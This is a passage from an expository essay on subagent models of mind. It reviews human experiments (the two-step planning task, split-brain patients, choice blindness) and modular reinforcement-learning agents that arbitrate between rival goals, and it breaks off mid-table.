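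Distraction could also explain why people paid. Participants without access to the story gave 4.2 correct answers on average, and those who were free to read it gave 3.8. The gap was about the same after Toussaert adjusted for differences in their rankings, though the evidence for it is weak. At $2 an answer, the gap is worth about 80 cents, which is more than the highest price anyone could offer. Someone who wanted only to maximize her earnings, and knew that thinking about the story would distract her, would therefore have had good reason to pay. She would have an imperfect module for attention, but no subagent that wanted to read. To test this, an experimenter could pay a fixed sum for the task and deduct $2 from anyone who reads the story. Distraction would then not reduce earnings, so anyone who still paid to remove the choice would probably be avoiding the discomfort of resisting.

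### Choosing with and without a world model

Experiments can also test whether people plan using a world model or repeat what has worked before. The standard test is the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. Seventeen people each played about 200 rounds. In each round, a player first chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other character's screen 30 per cent of the time. There, the player chose between two more options, each with some chance of paying money. These chances changed slowly, so players had to keep learning.

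Suppose character A usually leads to pink and character B usually leads to blue. A player chooses A, unexpectedly lands on blue, picks an option there and wins. A model-free player has learned that choosing A ended in a reward, so she is more likely to choose A again. A model-based player has learned that blue is now worth visiting, and that B is more likely to lead there. If the win raises her estimate of her chance of winning on blue by 10 percentage points, her estimate for B rises by 7 points and her estimate for A by 3.

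| What followed the choice of A | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Pink (usual), reward | More likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |
| Pink (usual), no reward | Less likely to repeat A | Less likely to repeat A |
| Blue (rare), reward | More likely to repeat A | Less likely to repeat A |
| Blue (rare), no reward | Less likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |

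As a group, the players fell between the two patterns. They tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, but this tendency also depended on whether the coloured screen had been the usual one. Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which each player calculates a model-free value and a model-based value for each character and chooses according to a weighted sum of the two. The median weight was 61 per cent on the model-free value and 39 per cent on the model-based one. Individual players differed a good deal, with 14 of the 17 clearly showing the effect of reward, ten clearly showing the sign of planning, and seven showing both.

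The weighted sum is an arbitration rule, but the two components it combines are not subagents, because both pursue the same monetary reward. They can still favour different characters after a rare transition.

### Muddled models

The mixture may partly result from the instructions. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) suggested that people who look partly model-free may be planning with a wrong model of the task. For example, a player might believe that the character she picks first directly affects her luck on the coloured screen. If she chose A and won, she would have a reason to choose A again whichever colour she saw, and an observer would conclude that she was not planning.

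*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) reports that many participants misunderstood the task in important ways, and that purely model-based agents with a wrong model can look as if they mix model-based and model-free learning. To prevent such misunderstandings, the researchers embedded the task in a story about magic carpets or spaceships, which explained why a journey sometimes ended in the wrong place. People given these more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence.

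Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) show that fairly small changes to the design can make a purely model-free agent produce the pattern usually taken as a sign of planning. Researchers can therefore infer a strategy from the pattern in the table above only if they have worked out what each kind of learner would do in that exact version of the task.

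When other researchers repeated the magic carpet experiment with 59 people and the same improved instructions, they again found a mixture of planning and model-free influence, with significantly less sign of planning than in the original. Leaving out the people who failed questions about the rules made no meaningful difference, so misunderstanding the rules is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a second group of 59, the options stayed in fixed places on the screen, which let players associate a symbol with a particular hand movement. Their choices depended somewhat more on past reward than the first group's did. The statistical evidence for this difference was modest, but it suggests that some of the model-free influence comes from practised movements.

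People seem to need some knowledge of how the task works before they plan. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* describes 21 people whose first choice was between coloured shapes. The experimenters told them that this choice would affect which shapes came next, but not that only the colour mattered. The group's choices depended on past reward and showed no sign of planning. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Explicit knowledge of task structure* that such knowledge is the main factor in whether people act in a model-based way. This conclusion fits both the original mixture and the effect of clearer instructions.

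How much people plan also depends on whether planning is worth the effort. The original task gave players little incentive to plan, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out, so a player could understand the rules perfectly and still have good reason not to plan. According to *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025), the demands of the environment guide how much people rely on each strategy. The 61 per cent is therefore better read as a result from 17 people playing one version of a game than as a fixed feature of the mind.

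People who can plan ahead may not do so in a simple game like the two-step task. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* compared people with damage to a region at the front of the brain, people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and healthy people. Those with damage to the frontal region looked less far ahead in a board game called Four-in-a-Row, but in a version of the two-step task, none of the groups, including the healthy one, showed evidence of model-based planning.

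### What a brain scan can locate

If people combine two ways of valuing an action, each might be computed in a different part of the brain. Daw and colleagues tested this by scanning their 17 players with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of large numbers of neurons. They focused on the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain whose activity follows reward prediction errors. A prediction error is how much better or worse things turn out than the person expected. On the standard account, these signals come from a model-free learner, which does not represent which character leads to which colour.

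Daw and colleagues first calculated the prediction errors that a model-free learner would have made in each round. They then calculated how those errors would differ if the expectations had come from a model-based learner. This difference helped to explain activity in the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain, which it should not have done if the region served only the model-free learner. In the right ventral striatum, the model-based contribution was also larger in people whose choices showed more planning. The researchers conclude that the results challenge the idea of a separate model-free learner and suggest a more integrated system.

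A second analysis, which gave less clear results, looked at brain activity at the start of each round, when a player expects more or less from the choice she is making. Reward in the previous round affected this activity, as expected from model-free learning, but the activity showed no significant sign of planning across the group as a whole. Again, people who planned more in their choices showed more sign of planning in their brain activity.

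The mixed signal is good evidence against a purely model-free ventral striatum but weaker evidence against two learners, because separate learners elsewhere in the brain could both send their predictions there. A scan that adds up the activity of many neurons would show the mixture whether the brain had one learner or two. Feher da Silva and Hare's criticism also applies to the scan results, which were compared with values from a model that assumes players understood the task. A player who was planning with a wrong model could have produced some of the apparently model-free activity.

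Thaler and Shefrin's distinction between a planner and a doer also raises the question of whether the brain values immediate and delayed rewards in separate systems or on one scale. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier scanning study which suggested that different circuits between the cortex and the basal ganglia predict reward over different lengths of time. It also describes the basal ganglia and part of the frontal cortex as encoding the subjective values that drive behaviour. These claims are compatible, since the brain could combine predictions from several circuits into one value.

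Suppose a scan shows that one brain region responds more when a person could have money today, and another when she would have to wait a month. The two regions could be a doer and a planner, but the first might instead respond to whatever she wants most, since people usually prefer to get money sooner. A fairer comparison would use rewards that she finds equally attractive. If she is indifferent between $20 today and $30 in a month, a region that tracks overall value should respond equally to both, while the doer's region should respond more to the $20.

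Finding a single region that tracks overall value would not rule out a separate planner and doer. If the two make decisions by adding up their values, the brain has to represent the total somewhere, and that region would look the same whether the total came from two subagents or from one agent with two considerations. Researchers would learn more by changing the activity of one supposed part. If weakening the doer's region made people more patient without changing how much they liked money, that would be evidence that the region drives choices toward immediate reward. Even then, the region might only supply information about when a reward will arrive.

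### Adding up goals while walking

Most of these experiments involve a few artificial choices. Zhang and colleagues studied something closer to everyday behaviour and asked whether a sum of separate goals can predict how people walk. Twenty-five students wearing headsets walked through a virtual room 8.5 metres long and 7.3 metres wide, which contained a path, blue spheres and red cubes. Depending on the condition, the researchers told them to follow the path, to follow it and avoid the cubes, to follow it and collect the spheres, or to do all three. Each student crossed the room four times in each condition, with a different layout every time.

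Zhang and colleagues model the walker as three components, one each for the path, the spheres and the cubes. They call these modules, but each has its own reward, so they are subagents in the sense used here. An object contributes

*r* × γ^*d*

to the value of a step, where *r* is the component's reward, *d* is how far away the object will be after the step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 1, even distant objects matter. The walker adds up the contributions of all the objects and tends to step in the direction with the highest total.

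When people had all three tasks, the average estimates of *r* were about 0.18 for spheres, −0.42 for cubes and 0.40 for the path, and the discount factors were about 0.77, 0.68 and 0.94. Suppose a step to the left would leave a walker one unit from a sphere, one from a cube and four from the next point on the path, while a step to the right would leave her three units from each.

| Component | Step left | Step right |
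|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.139 | 0.082 |
| Cube | −0.286 | −0.132 |
| Path | 0.312 | 0.332 |
| Total | 0.165 | 0.282 |

She should go right. Without the cube, the totals would be 0.451 and 0.414, and she should go left.

To test the model, the researchers estimated each person's rewards and discount factors from three crossings and used them to predict the fourth. When people had all three tasks, the predicted direction of each step was wrong by 28 degrees on average. A standard method that did not divide the walker into components was wrong by 51 degrees, and random guesses would be wrong by 90. The best version with one fixed discount factor was wrong by 32 degrees, so giving each component its own discount factor helped a little.

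The undivided method had to learn about every combination of objects from roughly 300 steps, while the divided model needed only a reward and a discount factor for each kind of object. The divided model's success shows that dividing the problem is an efficient way to predict what walkers do from little data. It does not show that the best possible single-agent model would do worse, since a single agent could have the totals as its preferences.

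More impressively, the estimates carried over from one set of instructions to another. Zhang and colleagues estimated the value of spheres from crossings in which people had to collect spheres but not avoid cubes, and the value of cubes from crossings in which they had to avoid cubes but not collect spheres. After rescaling, these values were 0.177 and −0.415, close to the 0.180 and −0.422 estimated when people did both. Adding a goal to this task therefore barely changed the relative importance of the other goals, as we would expect if people build complex behaviour out of reusable parts.

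The walkers also showed a small sign of conflict. They swerved around cubes even when they were told only to follow the path, perhaps because they were used to avoiding real obstacles. A goal that keeps influencing someone when it doesn't serve her current task behaves somewhat like a subagent. But the walkers may simply have disliked the idea of bumping into things, and swerving around a virtual cube is very different from akrasia.

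The researchers chose the three components by hand and assumed that people add up their values, without comparing this with other arbitration rules. They could test the assumption with layouts in which valuing each component separately leads to poor choices. The model values each sphere as though the walker could go straight to it, even if cubes block the way. Someone who plans the whole route would account for the detour from the start and might ignore the sphere. If people set off towards the sphere and turned away only when they reached the cubes, that would support separate components.

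### Do fast and slow features go together?

Many psychologists describe two kinds of thinking. One is fast, effortless, unconscious and hard to control, and the other is slow, effortful, conscious and controlled. The first can seem to correspond to model-free learning and giving in to temptation, and the second to planning and restraint. The division is useful only if these features tend to occur together. Four features with two settings each can combine in 16 ways, but a strict two-system theory allows only two.

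Everyday examples of the other combinations are easy to find. A practised driver who brakes for a child reacts quickly and with little effort, but she brakes on purpose and would not have braked for a paper bag. Someone who lies awake worrying about money is thinking slowly, consciously and with effort, yet he cannot stop. A defender of two systems could reply that both contribute to each example. That may be true, but the defender then needs a way to tell which system did what without relying on the features the theory is supposed to explain.

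The two-step task only partly supports the match between habit and model-free learning. Psychologists traditionally define a habit as a response to a situation that does not depend on the response's outcome, whereas a model-free learner learns everything from past outcomes. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* mentions this difference as one reason critics doubt that the task measures habit. Habits should also strengthen with practice, but in the one experiment that varied the amount of practice, longer training made players look more model-based. The players may still have been learning the rules, which would have hidden any growth in habit.

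The match between planning and self-control holds up poorly outside the laboratory. Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity*, had 236 people play a two-step task while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The same people received questions eight times a day for a week about what they currently wanted, whether it conflicted with one of their goals, and whether they had given in. They reported a desire in 72 per cent of 13,190 questionnaires, and 40 per cent of those desires conflicted with a personal goal. They gave in to 56 per cent of the conflicting desires.

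People gave in to a desire more often when it was strong and less often when the conflict felt serious. How much they planned in the two-step task did not predict whether they gave in, and neither did the two brain responses that the researchers used as signs of planning. One of those responses was related to giving in, but only in combination with people's scores for impulsivity and compulsivity. This may be a real effect, but adding the combinations did not improve the statistical model enough to justify the extra complexity.

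The task could be a poor measure of how people plan in their own lives. The study of drinking intentions found that goal-directed behaviour did predict the real-life impact of those intentions in people with alcohol use disorder, so planning may help some people act on some intentions. Still, if one slow system handled both looking ahead and holding back, we would expect a clearer connection among the 236 people.

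This is a problem for two-part models of the mind that assign a set of features to each part. Dai and Alexander both assign speech to the conscious part, but they disagree about which part acts. To choose between them, we would have to know whether the processes that explain an action also produce it. People who plan in the two-step task can often say how the task works, which suggests that planning and conscious knowledge do occur together in that task. This doesn't show that people know why they chose as they did.

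## Split-brain patients and mistaken self-explanation

An experimenter testing whether people know why they acted needs cases where she knows the cause of an action and the person explaining it does not. An operation for severe epilepsy has provided some of these cases.

### Cutting the corpus callosum

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's left and right hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to relieve epilepsy that nothing else controlled, and in some patients they also cut smaller connections between the hemispheres. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that patients seemed so normal afterwards that the brain researcher Roger Sperry wondered what the callosum did.

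Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found the effects of the operation in the 1960s by controlling which hemisphere received a picture. The patient looked at a point in the middle of a screen while a picture appeared to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move to it. A picture to the left of the point reaches only the right hemisphere, and a picture to the right reaches only the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. Patients could name pictures shown on the right. When a picture appeared on the left, they often said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the matching object with their left hand.

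*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known case. A picture of a chicken claw reached a patient's left hemisphere, and a picture of a snow scene reached his right. Asked to point to cards that went with what he had seen, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The experimenter asked him why. His speech depended on the left hemisphere, which had no information about the snow, so the accurate answer about the shovel would have been that he didn't know. Instead, according to *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex*, he said the shovel was for cleaning the chicken coop.

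A confabulation is a false explanation that someone gives sincerely. Gazzaniga attributes confabulations like this one to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which makes sense of whatever the person does. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Our Divided Brain* gives another example. The instruction "Walk" reaches only the patient's right hemisphere. He gets up and, when asked why, says he is going to get a Coke. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient, TJ, who could not arrange four coloured cubes into a square with her right hand and said that something was wrong with her vision. She then completed five of six patterns correctly with her left hand, so her explanation was clearly wrong. This is an anecdote, however, because she had made only two attempts with her right hand.

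The man who pointed to the shovel could see his choice and knew that chicken coops need cleaning, so he could infer a plausible reason without knowing about the snow. A bystander who had seen the claw but not the snow could have suggested the same reason, so the man's answer was not introspection. His explanation for choosing the chicken was correct, but he may have inferred that too. We cannot tell from how fluent or confident an explanation is whether the speaker had access to the cause, and the same is true of a language model's reports about itself. A mistaken explanation also need not serve a hidden purpose. Alexander's "public relations" part invents motives to make a person look good, but there was nothing embarrassing about the snow.

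The man had the same instruction for both hands, to find a matching card. His hands picked different cards because his two hemispheres had received different pictures. The case therefore shows that one part of a brain can have information that another lacks, but it gives no sign of two subagents with rival goals.

### One mind or two

Many researchers nevertheless concluded that a split-brain patient has two conscious minds, one of which cannot speak. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) ask in *Split-Brain* whether the patient has one first-person perspective or two. They describe a patient, Joe, who learned to play a guessing game with himself. A digit appeared on his left, he guessed it aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. It looks as if one mind was giving hints to another, but Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble finding the word, in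 which case the game helped him say it.

*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) gives more impressive evidence for two streams of consciousness. In one experiment, split-brain patients remembered two sequences of visual patterns at once, one on each side, which people with intact brains could not do. In another, patients found a target about twice as fast when the items were divided between the two sides, while people with intact brains gained no advantage. When researchers showed the word "hot" to one hemisphere of a patient and "dog" to the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog.

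These results show that the hemispheres can process information separately, but this may not amount to two minds, because many unconscious processes also run separately in a healthy brain. The best candidates for rival goals are cases in which a patient reaches for one piece of clothing and the other hand takes something else. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* argues that these patients do not have two personalities, since they describe a misbehaving limb and report no second person inside them. But we would expect the same reports if there were a second person who could not speak. A better reason for caution is that such conflicts happen only occasionally. De Haan and colleagues suggest that they may occur mainly soon after surgery, before the hemispheres have learned to coordinate.

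Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, challenged the textbook account after extensive tests of two patients. As expected, the patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. But they noticed pictures anywhere in the field, and recognised their location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. This remained true when they were highly confident, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign of conscious sight. One patient was better at matching pictures to other pictures when they appeared on the left, and to words when they appeared on the right, regardless of how the patient answered. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single perceiver.

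Volz and colleagues replied that the hemispheres could be two perceivers who have learned to signal to each other. For example, one hemisphere could infer from a tiny movement of the eyes or face where the other had seen something. They call this cross-cueing, and an earlier patient, LB, shows how it might work. LB could say which number from 2 to 9 had appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. If he had simply seen the number, 9 should have taken no longer than 2. He admitted that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

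Pinto and colleagues objected that their patients were not significantly slower when they pointed to a picture's location with the hand on the opposite side. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had had many years to practise cross-cueing, and that either hemisphere may guide either hand in simple pointing. Hand control cannot explain correct spoken answers about pictures on the left, so the response times for those answers are important evidence, but Pinto and colleagues did not report them. Volz and colleagues also say that when the answer had to come from the hemisphere that did not receive the image, the patient could report where a picture was but not what it was, whereas Pinto and colleagues report success at both.

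Deeper brain connections survive the operation and may also carry information between the hemispheres, though they probably cannot do everything the callosum does. In simulations summarised in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025), these connections were not enough to keep the hemispheres' activity widely coordinated. They might still carry something as simple as the location of a flash.

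De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides, agree that the evidence is insufficient to settle how many conscious agents a patient has. They propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to indicate the choice by imagining something specific, which researchers could try to detect in each hemisphere separately with a scanner. If two agents chose independently and had no preferences, their choices would match on about five questions out of twenty. Consistent agreement would be harder to interpret, because two hemispheres that have shared a life might both prefer the same option, so the experimenters would need options that the patient has no reason to prefer.

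*Visual integration across fixation* suggests a compromise in which one conscious mind has divided unconscious processing. The patient in its two experiments did not automatically combine what appeared on the two sides, but could still do so deliberately, and was unaware that the automatic process had failed. On either view, the patient's self-model lacked an important fact about how the patient's vision worked.

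### One centimetre of callosum

A surgical complication has since let researchers study how much connection the hemispheres need. Fernandez (2025) reports in *New findings in split-brain science* that the surgeon of a patient called BT meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped when an artery became dangerously congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back. Bekir and colleagues compared BT with three patients whose callosum was completely cut and recorded how many answers each got right.

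| Test | BT (1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | – |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Locate a touch using the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locate a touch using the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
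| Name an object held in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT passed all the tests, although Bekir and colleagues had expected him to pass only the visual ones, because his remaining fibres belong to a section that researchers usually associate with vision. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found the same contrast in brain scans. Activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients who had some fibres left, even if only a centimetre, but not in patients with a complete cut.

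BT first took these tests almost six years after his operation, while the others took them between six months and three years after theirs. His brain may have had time to reroute information through the remaining fibres. Time alone was probably not enough, since the patients in Pinto's experiments still could not compare the two sides many years after surgery. The tests were also easy to pass with a narrow connection, because BT only had to transfer a number from one to five, the position of a finger or the identity of a common object from one hemisphere to the other. Subtler tests might have revealed something he had lost.

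Bekir and colleagues also think that their three complete cases count against Pinto's claim of unified control. TJ's results best support this view. She could locate a touch on her left hand with that hand but not with her right, and she said she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand. The visual test is less informative because the patients gave only spoken answers, so it cannot show whether NR and TJ would have done better with stimuli on the left if they had responded with their left hands. The numbers are also small, and one more correct answer would have given NR the same score as BT for naming objects in the left hand.

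The patients also differ from one another, and from people without epilepsy. NR could copy block patterns equally well with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks or because both his hemispheres already handled them before surgery. Severe epilepsy, which many patients have had for years, may change how the brain is organised long before surgery. Full split-brain surgery is now rare, so researchers will probably have few chances to learn how typical these patients are. Even if some of them have two minds, the operation may have created the second one, since a healthy brain has the whole callosum and BT seems to manage well with a centimetre of it.

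### Choices people did not make

People with intact brains also give mistaken explanations. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about what causes what. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who only read about a situation tend to give the same explanations. Some of the shoppers' answers may still have been partly true, because a shopper who said she liked the last pair she touched for its smoothness may really have felt it as smoother, without realising that its position caused the feeling.

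In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly change the outcome of a choice after someone has made it. For example, a participant picks one of two photographs of faces, and the experimenter gives her the other one and asks why she chose it. If she praises the smile on the face she rejected, that smile cannot be why she chose the other face.

In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people chose one face from each of 15 neutral pairs and 15 sad pairs, and the experimenters swapped three choices in each set. Participants detected 34 per cent of the swaps with neutral faces and 18 per cent with sad faces. Twenty-seven people missed all three neutral swaps and eight caught them all, while 36 missed all three sad swaps and one caught them all.

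These figures depend heavily on when the researchers ask. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about one in ten adolescents noticed a swap at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. Some may have been too polite to mention it, and others may have claimed to have noticed once they realised there had been a trick. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues from participants' pupil measurements and behaviour that many people detect a swap without saying so, and suggests that people accept the wrong photograph when they only weakly remember their choice. The participants most likely to confabulate would then be those who barely preferred one face to the other and had little to remember.

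None of these cases requires a second agent. A participant who explains the wrong choice may have one goal throughout, to give the experimenter a sensible answer, and may base that answer on the photograph in her hand because she has nothing better to go on. The shopper and the man with the shovel could have had the same goal and based their answers on what was in front of them.

A mistaken explanation may still affect what people do next. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in earlier experiments came to prefer the option they had originally rejected, at least for a few seconds. So a participant's false belief about what she likes could become true because she acted on it. She might also like the face in the swapped photograph better because she had spent longer looking at it. To separate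 these explanations, researchers could show everyone the swapped photograph for the same length of time and ask only half of them to explain their choice.

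## Learning agents built whole and built in parts

A designer can build two artificial agents that differ only in how their minds are divided, which nobody can do with people. The designer of the divided agent has to choose a rule for arbitrating between its subagents. Suppose an agent stands between food to the west and water to the east, and its two subagents value its options like this (the numbers are invented).

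| | West | Stay | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food subagent | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Water subagent | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 6 | 5 |

If the values are added, the agent stays, much as adding them made the woman with the report answer email. If the highest single value wins, the agent goes west or east, depending on how it breaks the tie. Staying is a sensible compromise if the 3s reflect a little food and a little water where the agent stands, but it is a bad choice if they have another source, as they easily can.

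### Giving way to whoever would lose most

Letting the subagent with the strongest value choose the action ignores what the other subagents lose. In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) introduced a rule that lets the subagent that would lose most by being overruled choose instead. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions. One subagent values them at 1.1 and 1, and the other at 0 and 0.9. The strongest value, 1.1, selects the first action, which gives the second subagent nothing. But the first subagent would lose only 0.1 if the agent took the second action, while the second subagent would lose 0.9 if it didn't. Under W-learning the second subagent therefore chooses, and the two together get 1.9 instead of 1.1.

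A subagent may not be able to work out its loss in advance, because another subagent's action may mean nothing to it. It therefore learns from being overruled. Each time this happens in a situation *x*, it moves its bid *W*(*x*) a little towards

*Q*(*x*, *a*) − [*r* + γ max *Q*(*y*, *b*)].

Here *Q*(*x*, *a*) is the value the loser expected from its own suggestion *a*, *r* is the reward it got, and *y* is the situation the agent ended up in. The maximum is over the actions *b* available there, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The winner does not update its bid. If it did, the bid would fall towards zero, since the winner loses nothing by being obeyed, and it would soon lose the lead. Humphrys also rejects the simpler rule that every loser raises its bid in *An abstract decentralised model of mind*, because all the bids would then rise without limit.

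When the subagents share the same actions, they can compare losses immediately. The agent picks a leader at random, and another subagent takes over if it would lose more than the leader has bid. If the food subagent leads first, with a bid of zero, the water subagent takes over with a bid of 5, the amount it would otherwise lose. The food subagent would also lose 5, but that does not exceed the bid, so the agent goes east. If the water subagent had led first, the agent would have gone west. The agent never stays, because neither subagent suggests staying.

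Humphrys compared several designs in a simulated house robot that had to vacuum dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. These are the average scores per 100 steps.

| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| One learner for everything | 6.3 |
| Hand-written list of priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, each subagent bidding on its own limited view | 13.4 |
| Subagents with a learned switch between them | 13.6 |
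| W-learning, each subagent bidding on the full situation | 14.9 |
| Strongest value wins | 15.3 |
| Biggest loss wins, compared immediately | 18.2 |

The contest was uneven because, for every design with subagents except the learned switch, a genetic search tried many combinations of subagent reward sizes and kept the one that scored best. The single learner had no comparable search, although Humphrys adjusted its network and training. The learned switch is a better comparison because it didn't need the search, and it still scored more than twice as much as the single learner. However, its subagents had much less to learn. The single learner faced about 1.2 million possible situations with nine actions in each, while the fire subagent needed to know only the direction of any smoke and whether it came through a wall.

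Humphrys described adding up the values but did not test it. He expected it to serve the majority, so that several subagents with little at stake might outvote one that was about to lose its goal for good. He also expected the agent to dither, never following any goal through to the end.

### When every part expects to be in charge

The 3s for staying could come from a mistake about what the agent will do next. Suppose the trip ends when the agent reaches food or water, and a reward one step later is worth 0.6 of the same reward now. The food subagent values waiting a step at 0.6 × 5 = 3, because it assumes that the agent will then go west. The water subagent also arrives at 3, because it assumes that the agent will then go east, and they cannot both be right. After one step of waiting, the values are unchanged, so the agent keeps waiting and never eats or drinks.

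In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues call such a situation an attractor. It resembles the story of Buridan's ass, which is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose. But the agent can get stuck even when its goals are unequal. If the water were worth only 4, staying would still add up to 0.6 × (5 + 4) = 5.4, more than the 5 for going west. With two goals, the agent gets stuck whenever the discount factor is greater than the larger reward divided by the sum of both. The subagents can know exactly where the food and water are. They are wrong only about what the agent will do next, so the fault is in its self-model.

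Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already found that adding the subagents' values leads to the best overall behaviour when they learn by Sarsa, but not when they learn by Q-learning. A Q-learning subagent estimates the value of an action by assuming that its own favourite action will come next, while a Sarsa subagent uses the action that the agent actually takes next. With Sarsa, if the agent kept waiting, both subagents would learn that waiting brings nothing, and their values for it would fall to zero. Going west, with a total of 5, would then beat waiting. Once the agent had settled on going west, the food subagent would value a step of waiting at 3 and the water subagent at 0, so the agent would have no reason to wait.

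This remedy also removes much of the difference between a divided agent and a whole one. Laroche and colleagues prove that if every subagent sees the full situation and learns from the action with the highest total value, their values add up to those of a single Q-learner with the combined reward. The proof assumes that each value is a separate entry in a table, as in the food and water example. Each subagent still has its own reward, but no experiment on the agent's behaviour could show that it has parts.

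Subagents can make a bigger difference when each observes only part of the situation. Laroche and colleagues tested this in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves around a maze with 76 positions, gains a point for each fruit and loses ten for touching either of two ghosts. The game has about 10²⁸ possible states. The divided agent has one subagent for each place where a fruit might be and one for each ghost. A fruit subagent needs only the player's position as input, so it has 76 states to learn about.

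The maximum score averages 37.5. Two undivided agents with deep neural networks levelled off near 20, and a simpler undivided learner, which had the same input features as the divided agent, did worst. Most of the divided agents did considerably better. The exception, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 whose subagents each learned as if it alone would act, kept getting stuck. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 gave the same design the best score, but subagents that learned from the agent's real choices came close with a discount factor of 0.9. Those subagents were all estimating the results of one shared course of action, so most of the gain over the undivided agents came from splitting one enormous learning problem into many small ones, rather than from subagents pursuing rival plans.

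### Four needs in one grid

In Pac-Boy and the house robot, the subagents had simpler inputs than the undivided agent. Dulberg and colleagues removed that advantage. Their grid world has four resources, each most plentiful around a different spot, and the agent has an internal level for each resource. Moving to a square raises each level by the amount of the matching resource there, and every level falls by 0.004 a step. The levels start at 0.5, and the agent's task is to keep all four at 5. It can see the resources only in a three-by-three patch around it, and it has to learn during a single run of 30,000 steps.

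The monolithic agent has one network and one reward for all its needs. The modular agent has four smaller networks, each with a reward for one need, and it moves in the direction with the highest total value. Every network receives the same inputs, and each design has about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The researchers tuned the monolithic agent first, and it did best with a discount factor of 0.5. They then gave the modular agent the same settings, so any advantage from tuning should have gone to the monolithic agent.

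Learners like these usually start with random moves to find out what is where. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random moves from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over a period that they varied from one step to 10,000. The monolithic agent did better with longer periods, while the modular agent did about equally well with any length of period. With almost no random exploration, the modular agent matched or beat the best monolithic agents. The researchers suggest that pursuing one need makes the agent explore in ways that help it meet the others. While the agent is looking for water, for example, the network for food learns about places where it would not have sent the agent.

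In another test, they fixed one of the four levels at 20 for the second half of the run, a higher value than either agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels stable, while the monolithic agent's levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover. The modular agent had also reached stable levels sooner in the first half of the run. In the same group's 2023 simulations of changing environments, modular agents kept their advantage with larger numbers of needs.

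### Rival goals or easier lessons

The equal parameter counts make this a fairer contest than the one between house robots, but the two agents do not have quite the same goal. Let *d* be a level's distance from its target of 5. Each subagent's reward is the fall in its own *d*². The monolithic agent's reward is the fall in

√(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴).

The two rewards agree when only one level is off target. Otherwise, the same improvement can give the monolithic agent a much smaller reward. Suppose one level's distance from its target falls from 2 to 1.

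| The other three levels | Monolithic agent's reward | Reward for that need's subagent |
|---|---|---|
| All on target | 3 | 3 |
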